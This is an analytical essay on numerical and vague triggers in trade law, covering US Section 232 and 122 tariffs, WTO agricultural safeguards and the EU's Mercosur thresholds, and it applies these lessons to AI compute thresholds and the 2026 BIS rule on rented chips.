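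The United States made a weaker claim and lost. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that excess global production capacity endangered industries the country needed for its defence. In December 2022 panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey held that this excess capacity did not amount to an emergency in international relations, which had to involve critical or serious tensions.

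The ruling had no practical effect. The United States rejected it and appealed in January 2023 to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear an appeal and had none. The United States had blocked new appointments for years, and the last member's term had ended in November 2020. Panel reports under appeal do not bind anyone until the appeal is decided, and these appeals are still pending. The tariffs had been in force for 56 months when the panels ruled, and Trump later raised them to 50%.

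### Section 232

The steel and aluminium tariffs rested in US law on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) explains that this section lets the president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security, after a finding by the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department also found the "unacceptable risk" in the Anthropic case. Section 232 does not define national security. It lists considerations, such as the production capacity needed for defence, and requires officials to recognize the close relation between national security and economic welfare. Almost any struggling industry could therefore qualify. The section sets no maximum rate or duration for the tariffs.

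US courts have reviewed Section 232 lightly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the law gave the president enough guidance to satisfy the Constitution. Steel importers brought the same challenge after 2018 and lost because of that precedent. One trade court judge, Gary Katzmann, had serious doubts about how much power the law transferred from Congress but considered himself bound by *Algonquin*. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears trade appeals, will intervene if the president clearly misreads the statute, commits a significant procedural violation or exceeds the power granted, but it does not reweigh the evidence of a threat.

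Section 232 does set numerical deadlines. The president has 90 days to decide on the Commerce Department's finding and another 15 to act. In August 2018, well after those deadlines, Trump doubled the tariff on Turkish steel to 50%. An importer challenged the increase and won in the Court of International Trade, but the Federal Circuit reversed in *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), holding that the president could adjust a measure later as part of a continuing plan. Although deadlines are about as easy to check as any legal condition, these constrained the president less than their wording suggests.

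Mondaq's *Latest Tariffs Struck Down By Court Of International Trade* (2026) notes that courts have upheld Section 232 tariffs, which helps explain why the administration kept using that provision after judges struck down its other tariffs.

### Section 122

Like Section 232, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 has a vague trigger, but its remedy is narrow. The president may impose a surcharge on imports when "fundamental international payments problems" require it, including to deal with "large and serious United States balance-of-payments deficits". According to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), the surcharge may not exceed 15%, and it may not last more than 150 days unless Congress extends it.

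No president had used Section 122 before 2026. On 20 February that year, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The same day, he used Section 122 to proclaim a 10% surcharge on most imports, effective from 24 February. The Cato Institute's *Section 122*, a critical analysis, reports that the proclamation relied on several deficits, including a $1.2 trillion goods trade deficit in 2024.

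The phrase "balance-of-payments deficit" does not specify which balance to measure. A country's balance of payments records all its transactions with the rest of the world by double entry, so the complete accounts always sum to zero. A deficit exists only in some part of them, and its size depends on which part. For example, a country could have a $1,000 billion deficit on trade and income, a $1,100 billion inflow of long-term investment and a $100 billion outflow of short-term private funds in the same year. It could then correctly report a $1,000 billion deficit on its current account (trade and income), a $100 billion surplus on its "basic balance" (which adds long-term investment), or a balance of zero once the short-term funds are also included.

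The administration chose the current account. It had earlier told the courts that trade deficits were "conceptually distinct" from balance-of-payments deficits, as Reason's *In New Tariff Cases, Trump Asserts 'Unreviewable' Power* (2026) points out. Its lawyers replied that the challengers had also changed their position, having once recommended Section 122 as the proper law for such tariffs. They also argued that if "balance-of-payments deficit" referred to the overall balance, which is always zero, no president could ever use the law.

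On 7 May the Court of International Trade ruled two to one against the tariffs. The majority asked what Congress had meant by "balance-of-payments deficits" in 1974 and found three measures in use at the time: liquidity, official settlements and the basic balance. It did not consider whether the deficits were large and serious, because both sides agreed that was the executive's decision, according to Mondaq's *The CIT Strikes Again*. Mondaq's *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026) quotes the court as accepting every factual statement in the proclamation as true. The tariffs failed because none of those statements described the kind of deficit the law required.

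The government had called the phrase "malleable". The majority replied that this argument "proves too much", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *US Court of International Trade Rules Against Trump's Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), whose author worked on the earlier case against Trump's emergency tariffs. The arithmetic supports the court. If accounts sum to zero and are not all zero, at least one must be negative. A president free to choose among them could therefore find a deficit in almost any year, so the trigger would impose almost no limit.

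Judge Stanceu dissented, objecting to striking down the proclamation for lacking one particular measurement when official statistics supported a large and serious deficit "by any reasonable measure" (quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Trade Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs*). He also pointed out that later in the 1970s US statisticians stopped publishing the balances used in 1974 as official measures, so the majority had tied the law to metrics that the government no longer reports. The challengers argued that such deficits cannot arise at all under floating exchange rates. The majority did not need to decide this, since the president could still use Section 122 for other purposes, such as preventing an imminent and significant fall in the dollar (Steptoe, *Trade Court Holds the Administration's Section 122 Tariffs to Be Unlawful*).

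The victory had little practical effect. The court granted relief to only three plaintiffs, two businesses and the state of Washington. The government appealed the next day, and on 11 June the Federal Circuit let it keep collecting the tariffs during the appeal, as ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) reports. WorldNetDaily's *Federal court hands win to Trump in war over tariffs* (2026), from a partisan conservative site, adds that the appeals court considered the government's case likely to succeed. The tariffs ran their full 150 days. After they expired, importers were still asking the Federal Circuit to uphold the May ruling, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

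This surcharge ended when it reached its time limit; litigation had not stopped it. But as it expired, the administration imposed new duties under Section 301 of the same act, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices. These duties cover 99.4% of US imports at rates of 10% or 12.5%, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Trump's latest global tariffs face trade court challenge* (2026), a republished press report. A cap in one law restrains officials much less when they can use another law that has no cap.

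### Late review of reasons

The first ruling against each restriction came after this much time in force:

| Restriction | In force from | First ruling against it | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine footwear safeguard | February 1997 | June 1999 | 28 months |
| US lamb safeguard | July 1999 | December 2000 | 17 months |
| US steel safeguard | March 2002 | July 2003 | almost 16 months |
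| US steel and aluminium security tariffs | March 2018 | December 2022 | 56 months |
| Section 122 surcharge | February 2026 | May 2026 | 72 days |

Some delay is inevitable, since nobody can challenge a restriction before it exists. Vague terms add to it by giving the parties more to argue about. They also make it harder for a court to suspend a restriction early, because a judge cannot quickly see whether the government is likely to lose. The fastest of these rulings took four times as long as the Anthropic order lasted.

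When a trigger is vague, reviewers concentrate on the officials' reasons because there is little else to check. In the footwear case, the Appellate Body approved of a panel that had asked whether Argentina considered all the relevant facts and gave a "reasoned explanation", rather than investigating the shoe industry afresh. This approach respects officials' expertise and can expose a careless decision. But an official who omitted two metrics can evaluate them in a second report and reach the same conclusion. Under a numerical trigger, rewriting the report cannot raise a score that fell below the threshold.

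Reviewing a government's reasons also depends on the government having stated them. The safeguards agreement requires a public investigation and a published report, and the reviewers in the footwear, lamb and steel cases worked largely from those reports. A court reviewing the Anthropic order would have had no such report.

### The case for leaving terms vague

Argentina argued in the footwear case that WTO members had never agreed on the methods the panel demanded, and that governments had some discretion where the agreement specified no method. If negotiators had insisted on a percentage, they might have ended up without an agreement. They needed one because governments had been evading the old rules by pressing trading partners to accept "voluntary" export limits. The 1995 agreement banned those limits and, Argentina maintained, relaxed some of the conditions for safeguards to encourage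 governments to give up such informal measures. On this view, a strict trigger can push officials to act outside the law, where nobody reviews their reasons.

Injury is also hard to reduce to one figure. *Safeguards* (Bown and Crowley, 2005) opens with Argentine shoes, Indian tyre rubber, Korean garlic and American wheat gluten, which all received temporary protection but differ in technology, cost structure and market. A 15% fall in output might be ordinary for garlic after a poor harvest but disastrous for a capital-intensive factory. A recession, a strong currency or heavy debts can cause the same fall without any increase in imports, so no threshold for output alone would sort these cases correctly.

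Negotiators agreed on some numbers, though not all. In the same agreement, they exempted developing countries that each supply no more than 3% of imports, provided that all such countries together supply no more than 9%. METI, Japan's trade ministry, also lists a separate special safeguard with numerical triggers for certain farm products.

The defence is strongest for the final judgement of whether and why an industry is seriously injured, and much weaker for the choices that decided several of these cases. Governments could have agreed in advance, without putting a number on serious injury, how to choose the starting year for comparing imports or whether lamb farmers belong to the meat industry. Congress could have specified in 1974 which balance it meant.

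## Numerical triggers in agricultural trade: what they settle and what they leave open

Trade law has numerical triggers for farm products. The governments that founded the WTO set no number for "serious injury" in the general safeguard rules, but they also agreed on a second safeguard, for agriculture, that depends on tonnages and prices. In 2026 the EU included numbers in another farm safeguard, for imports from Mercosur, but these only determine when officials must open an investigation.

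### The special agricultural safeguard

Before 1995, many governments limited farm imports through quotas, minimum prices and similar barriers. The WTO's *Agreement on Agriculture* required them to convert these barriers into ordinary tariffs. In return, Article 5 allows a government to charge an extra duty on a converted product when imports surge or arrive unusually cheaply, if it reserved this right in its list of commitments. The government does not have to show that its farmers were injured. Exporting countries agree not to retaliate against an extra duty that complies with the article.

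The volume trigger compares this year's imports with the average of the three preceding years for which data are available. The required increase depends on how much of the country's consumption those imports supply:

| Imports as a share of consumption | Base trigger, as a share of average imports |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 125% |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 110% |
| Over 30% | 105% |

The agreement gives no reason for these tiers, but they may be meant to roughly equalize how much of the market domestic farmers can lose before the government may respond. If imports hold 10% of the market, a 25% increase in imports equals 2.5% of consumption. So does a 10% increase when imports hold 25% of the market, or a 5% increase when they hold half.

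The formula then adjusts for demand. If M is average imports, b the base trigger and ΔC the latest annual change in domestic consumption, the threshold is b × M + ΔC, but never less than 1.05 × M.

Suppose a country imported 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000 tonnes of a product in the last three years, an average of 10,000, and that it consumes about 50,000 tonnes a year. Imports supply 20% of consumption, so the base trigger is 110%. If consumption rose by 400 tonnes in the latest year, the threshold is 11,000 + 400 = 11,400 tonnes. If consumption fell by 800 tonnes, the sum is 10,200, so the floor of 10,500 applies. Imports of 10,800 tonnes this year would therefore trigger the safeguard only in the second case, even though they are 200 tonnes lower than last year's.

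The extra duty may not exceed one third of the ordinary duty, and it expires at the end of the calendar or marketing year. On a product with a 30% tariff, the government in this example could add up to 10 percentage points. It may not charge the extra duty on goods already in transit under an earlier contract.

The price trigger applies to one shipment at a time. The government compares the import price, in its own currency, with a reference price, the product's average price in 1986–88. If the import price is no more than 10% below the reference price, there is no extra duty. If the gap is larger, the duty is 30% of the part between 10% and 40% of the reference price, 50% of the part between 40% and 60%, 70% of the part between 60% and 75%, and 90% of anything above 75%. If the reference price is 100 and a shipment arrives at 50, the duty is 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 14. The importer pays 64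 before ordinary duties, still far below the reference price. A government may not use the volume and price triggers on the same product at the same time.

A trader can work out most of this in advance. The US government even published the calculated thresholds, and the Foreign Agricultural Service (2005) listed 358,015 tonnes for beef and 2,105 tonnes for mutton. An importer of footwear or steel under the general safeguard rules had no comparable figure.

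The formula still leaves countries some choices, such as which years to average. *Tariff Implementation Issues* (2021), a paper the United States submitted to the WTO, compares two calculations for 2019. Taiwan averaged its imports over 2015 to 2017, while Japan used 2016 to 2018. If a country's imports were 8,000 tonnes in 2015 and grew by 1,000 tonnes a year through 2018, Taiwan's method would give an average of 9,000 tonnes and Japan's would give 10,000. At 110% of those averages, before any adjustment for consumption, the thresholds would be 9,900 and 11,000 tonnes.

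A footnote to Article 5 creates another loophole by applying the 125% trigger where a government does not take consumption into account. The footnote appears to be meant for countries without consumption data, but it is not limited to them. If consumption in the worked example had risen by 3,000 tonnes, the formula would set the trigger at 14,000 tonnes, while ignoring consumption would set it at 12,500. A government that wanted to act sooner would therefore have a reason to leave out its consumption figures.

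### How often governments used it

Most governments with the right to charge the extra duty hardly used it, even though they need only show that imports passed a numerical threshold. Thirty-nine WTO members originally reserved the right, and 33 still hold it separately because six have since joined the EU. Only eight used it between 2009 and 2018, according to the US paper for the WTO.

*Special Safeguard Mechanism for Agriculture* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) counts 528 uses of the volume trigger and 1,577 of the price trigger between 2004 and 2015. Taiwan accounted for about three quarters of the volume actions and the United States for 41% of the price actions. Das and colleagues suggest that many developing countries could not collect import figures from all their ports quickly enough to act before the year ended. Their best evidence comes from Barbados, which did not use the volume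 trigger on tomatoes, aubergines and some pork products between 1995 and 2003, although imports had met the condition. Barbados evidently wanted to protect these products, because it used the price trigger on them.

Some governments also preferred not to act. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, points out in *WTO's MC10* (2015) that many of its members depend on cheap imported food. The EU reported for ten consecutive marketing years that it had made the volume safeguard "operational" for some fruit and vegetables but had not "invoked" it.

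Article 5 permits an extra duty but never requires one, so the economy and politics can still influence the decision. The thesis *What Triggers a Special Agricultural Safeguard (SSG)?* analyses EU and US use of the price trigger from 1995 to 2023. It links the EU's decisions to real GDP and the COVID-19 pandemic, as well as to import prices and import growth. Since GDP is not in the trigger formula, this link suggests that the economy influenced the EU's decisions. It does not prove it, because a recession can also push prices below the threshold and so change how often the EU had the option to impose a duty.

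The US paper also examines whether volume-triggered actions followed real import surges. Imports had fallen from the previous year in 21% of the 375 volume actions. In 41%, imports were below 125% of their three-year average, so the government could not have acted without the lower thresholds that consumption data make available. US officials conclude that a surge did not directly cause every action.

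These figures do not show that anyone misused the safeguard. Imports can fall slightly after a huge increase and still be far above their recent average, and a government that applies the safeguard in such a year has followed the formula. The negotiators chose a metric that compares imports with their level in recent years, which is related to a sudden rise but different from it.

Outsiders could check these calculations only when governments reported them. Within 30 days of the end of each year, members must notify the WTO whether they used the safeguard. Of the notifications due between 2009 and 2018, members sent 10% on time and never sent 14%. The Philippines reported restricting preserved chicken for most of 2015, but US officials knew of no notice giving the import data and trigger calculation for that restriction. A precise threshold is little help to an importer if the agency that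 measures the imports does not publish the figures.

### A reference price from 1986–88

The price trigger is flawed in a different way, because its reference price is fixed at the 1986–88 level. Inflation and a falling currency raise import prices in local money, so a product's import price may stay above that level even after a steep fall in its world price.

The Philippines could use the safeguard on more than 100 products, but between 2004 and 2015 it never used the price trigger on more than five in one year. Das and colleagues use corn seed to explain why. The trigger price was 8.97 pesos per kilogram, while imports in 2018 cost 21.73 pesos, so no extra duty was allowed. Domestic prices had risen about sixfold since the late 1980s. If the trigger price had risen with them, it would have been 55.07 pesos, and imports would have been about 60% below it. Article 5 would then have allowed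 an extra duty of almost 11 pesos per kilogram.

Some governments could still use the trigger despite the fixed price. The United States used it 654 times over the same 12 years, and the EU used it 204 times. The negotiators had given all these governments the same formula, but inflation and exchange rates gradually made the trigger unusable for some of them, a change that required no vote.

Updating the reference price would have required another choice. In 2015 a group of developing countries proposed using the average of the most recent three years. For Philippine corn seed, import prices averaged about 25.8 pesos over 2016 and 2017, so the 2018 price was only 16% below that average. The same imports can look drastically or moderately cheap, depending on how the reference price is updated. A recent average also rises to match a lasting increase in imports. If imports double from 10,000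 to 20,000 tonnes and stay there, they are 200%, 150%, 120% and then 100% of the preceding three-year average. A 110% volume trigger would no longer be met in the fourth year, even if the higher level still hurts farmers.

### Article 6 of the EU's Mercosur regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2026/687 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets the European Union withdraw tariff preferences from Mercosur farm products that cause or threaten serious injury. Article 6 covers "sensitive products", which include beef, poultry, sugar, eggs, honey and citrus fruit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must open an investigation without delay when there is sufficient prima facie evidence of injury, meaning evidence strong enough to act on until somebody rebuts it.

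Article 6(3) then turns two percentages into such evidence. Imports must have risen by more than 5% against a three-year average, and they must be at least 5% cheaper than comparable domestic goods. The wording around these numbers matters as much as the numbers do:

- The Commission "shall" treat the figures as evidence. It has a duty here, where Article 5 of the WTO agreement gives governments only a permission.
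- It has this duty "in the absence of contrary indications". The text does not define a contrary indication, or specify how strong one must be and who has to produce it. Falling imports from the rest of the world might count, and so might record profits among EU farmers.
- The phrase "as a rule" appears twice. Next to the price gap, it suggests that a gap slightly under 5% might sometimes be enough. In the sentence on volume, it follows "three-year average", so it may permit a different averaging period.
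- Only imports "under preferential terms" count. The article does not specify the comparison to use before the trade agreement has produced three years of preferential imports.
- The imports must come from "a country concerned", which can mean Mercosur as a whole or one or more of its members. If Brazilian imports rise by 8% and the bloc's total by 2%, the choice decides the result.
- The domestic price is the "relevant" average for "like or directly competitive products", judged on "available data". For beef, somebody must decide which cuts to compare.

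Article 6(4) sets out an alternative test for price falls. The average import price must be more than 5% below its three-year average and at least 5% below the domestic price.

Under Article 6(5), the Commission "shall not be limited to the quantitative thresholds", and clear signs that an industry's economic situation is deteriorating, such as sustained falls in domestic prices, may be enough to open an investigation.

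Suppose preferential imports of a product averaged 40,000 tonnes over three years, have now reached 42,400, an increase of 6%, and cost 6% less than domestic goods. Both conditions in Article 6(3) hold, so the Commission must treat the figures as evidence of injury unless it can point to contrary indications.

If the tonnage is the same but the price is only 4% below the domestic one, the presumption does not apply, apart from whatever room "as a rule" provides. Article 6(4) does not apply either, because it requires the same price gap. The Commission may still open an investigation under Article 6(5), for instance if domestic prices have been falling for months. But with a price gap two points smaller than in the first case, it needs a reason to investigate rather than a reason not to.

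The thresholds therefore set a presumption about whether to investigate, which can be overridden in either direction. An exporter can still face an investigation when imports are below the thresholds. But a farmers' association knows which two figures to collect if it wants to make its request for an investigation hard to refuse.

### How negotiators arrived at the numbers

The Commission's original proposal required a 10% increase in imports. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, representing member governments, informally agreed on 8% (European Parliament, *Mercosur*, press release). The final text requires 5%. Parliament approved it on 10 February 2026 by 483 votes to 102 (European Parliament, *Bilateral safeguard clause of the EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement*, 2026). The Council had promised in a letter of 9 January to accept Parliament's position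 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

Beef imports probably did not become more dangerous to European farmers during those weeks. The regulation's recitals, where EU lawmakers give their reasons, do not explain why 5% is a better sign of serious injury than 8% or 10%. The timing suggests that the reasons were political, since the EU and Mercosur signed their agreement on 17 January and still needed Parliament's consent. The Council's statement on adopting the regulation, carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU-Mercosur* (2026), presented it as a promise kept to farmers.

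Imports that grow steadily by 5% a year are always about 10% above the average of the three preceding years, and imports that grow by 2.5% a year are just over 5% above it. By halving the threshold, the lawmakers therefore halved the steady growth rate that satisfies the volume condition, to a rate that many people would consider ordinary. In the worked example, 42,400 tonnes would have failed under both earlier versions, which required more than 44,000 tonnes and then more than 43,200.

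The lower threshold may still make little difference. The commentator bcapuzzi doubts, in *Will EU–Mercosur bilateral safeguards really matter?*, that imports will meet the trigger conditions, given existing quotas and price structures. For many sensitive products, the agreement grants lower tariffs only within a quota. Once importers fill a quota that has stopped growing, preferential imports cannot rise further, whether the threshold is 5% or 10%.

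A dispute over a similar numerical trigger helped to end a WTO negotiation. In 2005 ministers promised developing countries a new farm safeguard with volume and price triggers, but they had not agreed on what the triggers were for and left the "precise arrangements to be further defined". The VoxEU column *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism* traces the later failure to that decision.

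Trade ministers met in Geneva in July 2008 to conclude the main bargain of the Doha Round of WTO trade negotiations. The draft set the volume trigger at 110% of a rolling average of imports. India proposed 115%, while the United States would not go below the 140% that the WTO's director-general, Pascal Lamy, had suggested, as Kanth (2008) reported in *Safeguards deal rift jeopardises Doha trade talks*. If imports averaged 10,000 tonnes, India could have raised tariffs once they exceeded 11,500 tonnes under its own proposal, or 14,000 tonnes under the 140% trigger.

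The 140% figure applied when a country wanted to raise duties above the ceilings it had accepted before the Doha Round. Khor (2008), in *Trade*, reported that about 100 developing countries supported India's position. Ministers had settled 18 of 20 topics when the talks collapsed over the nineteenth, the safeguard, according to UN News's *Collapse of Doha round of global trade talks disappointing, says Ban* (2008).

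At a press briefing a few hours after the talks collapsed, Lamy said that those who feared disruption to normal trade wanted "as high as possible a trigger", while others wanted a lower one (quoted in another *Trade* report, Khor 2008). More than 60 hours of talks had not reconciled the two sides. Wolfe (2009), in *The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO*, warns against reducing the breakdown to a simple conflict of interests between the United States and India, and describes the safeguard as only part of the cause.

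In Lamy's account, a high trigger protects exporters from false triggers, while a low one protects farmers from missed triggers. Negotiators can use statistics to estimate how often a given trigger would lead to each mistake, but they still have to judge which mistake is worse and whose losses count for more. Bargaining is a legitimate way to make that judgment. But if negotiators leave no record of what they wanted the number to achieve, later officials have no principle for changing it when conditions change, as with the 1986–88 prices.

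The EU agreed on its threshold within months, while the WTO talks failed. Part of the reason must be that Mercosur governments had no vote on the EU's regulation, whereas India and the United States both had to accept the WTO text. Each percentage point was also easier to concede in the EU, because crossing its threshold only opened an investigation, while crossing the WTO threshold would have allowed governments to raise duties.

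Negotiators who focus on a threshold can overlook the conditions attached to it. A WTO draft from December 2008 kept the safeguard's 110% trigger and allowed larger duties above 115% and 135%, but it also added restrictions, including a price check and an exclusion for negligible imports. The South Centre simulated the effect of these two conditions, together with delays in trade data, using figures for 2004 to 2013. In a large sample, an average of 150 import surges a year passed the 110% threshold, but countries could have used the safeguard for only nine of them. Moving the trigger by a few points, as some proposed, would not have produced that 94% reduction. The South Centre supports a more generous safeguard, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

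### From an investigation to a restriction

Once the Commission opens an investigation, it must judge whether there is serious injury using a list of factors without thresholds or weights, much as officials do under the general safeguard rules. It must also find that the increase in imports resulted from the trade agreement. If it finds both, Article 11 provides that it "may" adopt a definitive safeguard, but does not require it to.

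In the 42,400-tonne example, then, the figures are enough to show that the Commission should look into the market. It needs other evidence to determine whether the extra 2,400 tonnes harmed farmers, or whether a disease outbreak or a rise in feed prices did. Even if it finds that the agreement caused serious injury, the thresholds don't determine whether it should restrict imports.

For sensitive products, the Commission must adopt any provisional safeguard within 21 days of opening the investigation, and only if delay would cause damage that is difficult to repair. It bases this decision on a preliminary look at the injury factors and again needs only prima facie evidence. The same 5% figures could therefore strongly influence a decision to raise duties for up to 200 days. To guard against mistakes, the regulation caps the duty at roughly what importers would have paid without the agreement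 and requires a prompt refund if the investigation finds that the conditions for a safeguard were not met.

The regulation also makes a decision to open an investigation easier to check than a decision not to open one. When the Commission opens an investigation, it must publish a notice that summarizes the facts, including import data, so outsiders can check whether the thresholds were met. It must also present a monitoring report at least every six months and publish an annual report on its use of the regulation. But Article 6 does not require the Commission to publish a reason when imports meet both thresholds and it finds "contrary indications", so a farmers' association could see the figures without learning why they were not enough.

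For AI, the non-exclusive threshold in Article 6(5) is a useful model if it governs only the decision to investigate. A law could require an agency to review any AI model that completes 40% of a set of attack tasks, and allow a review below 40% if the agency has other evidence, such as a confirmed attack carried out with the model. The developer of a model that scores 35% would lose some certainty, but would face only a review. The November 2026 chip rule applies a similar pattern to the restriction itself by letting BIS require licences below the threshold, so an exporter can lose a sale before anyone has investigated its case. A drafter who borrows Article 6(5) should still require a separate finding before any restriction. The drafter should also require the agency to publish its reasons whenever the threshold is met and it takes no action, a duty that Article 6 lacks.

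## Computing power and chip performance as the metric

The volume triggers for farm products work because customs officers record tonnages anyway. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, since developers and data centres already track how much of it they buy. Lawmakers measure it by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run and by the speed of the chips, expressed as total processing performance (TPP).

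### Estimating training compute

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, a word or part of a word. For such a model, engineers use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, which adds another 4.

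Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3.1 gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version. The estimate of training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the American one of 10²⁶.

A second estimate comes from the hardware. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, they would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the two estimates together imply that these ran at about 35% of their peak. A law that counted the chips' peak capacity rather than the operations they performed would put Llama 3.1 above 10²⁶.

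Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, if N counts only the active parameters, and 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold, if N counts all of them. Only the smaller figure approximates the work the chips did, but a rule that included the formula without defining N would allow either.

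A drafter must also decide which computation counts as training. The EU's AI Act counts work that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the total from either the hardware or the model, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

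### Rating a chip

In calculating TPP, BIS counts each multiply-accumulate operation, a multiplication followed by an addition, as two operations. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. Weighting by bit length stops a manufacturer from raising or lowering a chip's rating by quoting its speed in another number format. If the formats give different results, BIS uses the highest.

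The calculation of a chip's total processing performance (TPP) uses the manufacturer's own performance figures, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes. Manufacturers publish these figures to sell chips, so an exporter can check the TPP without testing the chip. Training compute is harder for outsiders to check because developers of leading closed models rarely publish their parameter or token counts.

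### FLOP thresholds in law

The same few numbers appear in several laws, with different effects:

| Threshold | Law | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", with duties to notify, test and reduce risks | Applies since August 2025 |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports; more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
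| 10²⁶ operations | New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, also with a $500 million revenue test | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| 10²⁶ operations | US control on model weights | Licence to export unpublished weights | Rescinded in November 2026 |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a presumptive trigger. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching it, or of learning that a model will, and may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering its capabilities, its number of users and other criteria. The developer must wait six months after designation before requesting a reassessment.

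The EU AI Act uses a numerical threshold to decide which developers must do safety work, but crossing it does not take a model off the market. For the most serious consequence, the Act sets no number and separately lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate".

The revenue test in the state laws spares small companies some of the paperwork and has little to do with how dangerous a model is. In California, a start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but it need not publish the full safety framework required of a larger company for the same model. A drafter who copied this test into a restriction would exempt dangerous models because their developers were small.

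BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a federal control on model weights that was closer to a real restriction. But the agency never enforced it, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so the 10²⁶ threshold for exporting a model left no record of licences, disputes or mistakes for drafters to learn from.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

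Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres outside China. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by setting a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for the computing power that a foreign data centre provides to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or any of about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo.

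Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of the chips in a group. An H100 is rated at 15,832, so exceeding the 12,000,000 threshold takes access to at least 758 of them (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 B300s, would also be enough.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low compared with the earlier framework. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year to one recipient without a licence. But that allowance covered a year's shipments, and a recipient could use it again the next year, while the new threshold covers the computing power that restricted customers can use at one time.

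At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Chips running at 40% of that peak would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day, taking almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore far below what a company needs to train a model at the American frontier in a reasonable time.

A cluster just under the threshold could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. At the same efficiency, 757 such chips, just under the threshold, would take about five months. BIS says it aims to limit the computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

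TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the chips are used. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon has access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, while one that rents 700 for five years does not, even though it performs far more computation. A drafter worried about training would do better to limit chip-hours. A limit on speed makes more sense for activities in which many chips must work at once, such as a large cyberattack.

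#### What to add together

The trigger depends on the data centre's customers rather than on the shipment. Suppose a data centre in Norway already rents 800 H100s, totalling 12,665,600 TPP, to a Chinese company. An exporter that knows this needs a licence to send the data centre one more chip, even if that chip is for a Norwegian hospital. This provision would not require a licence to send 5,000 chips to a neighbouring data centre with no restricted customers.

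Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether to combine the TPP of several restricted customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s, each has access to about 4,750,000 TPP, but together they have about 14,250,000. The firm warns that operators will need to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises tracking it for each customer group. An operator following Katten's advice could conclude that it needs no licence, while BIS concludes that it does.

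The same problem arises with buildings, because the rule combines "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary defines these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads *and* replicating data. Katten's summary uses *or* instead of *and*. If replication alone were enough, two sites that only kept backup copies of each other's files might count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies raise the method of aggregation in their comments to BIS.

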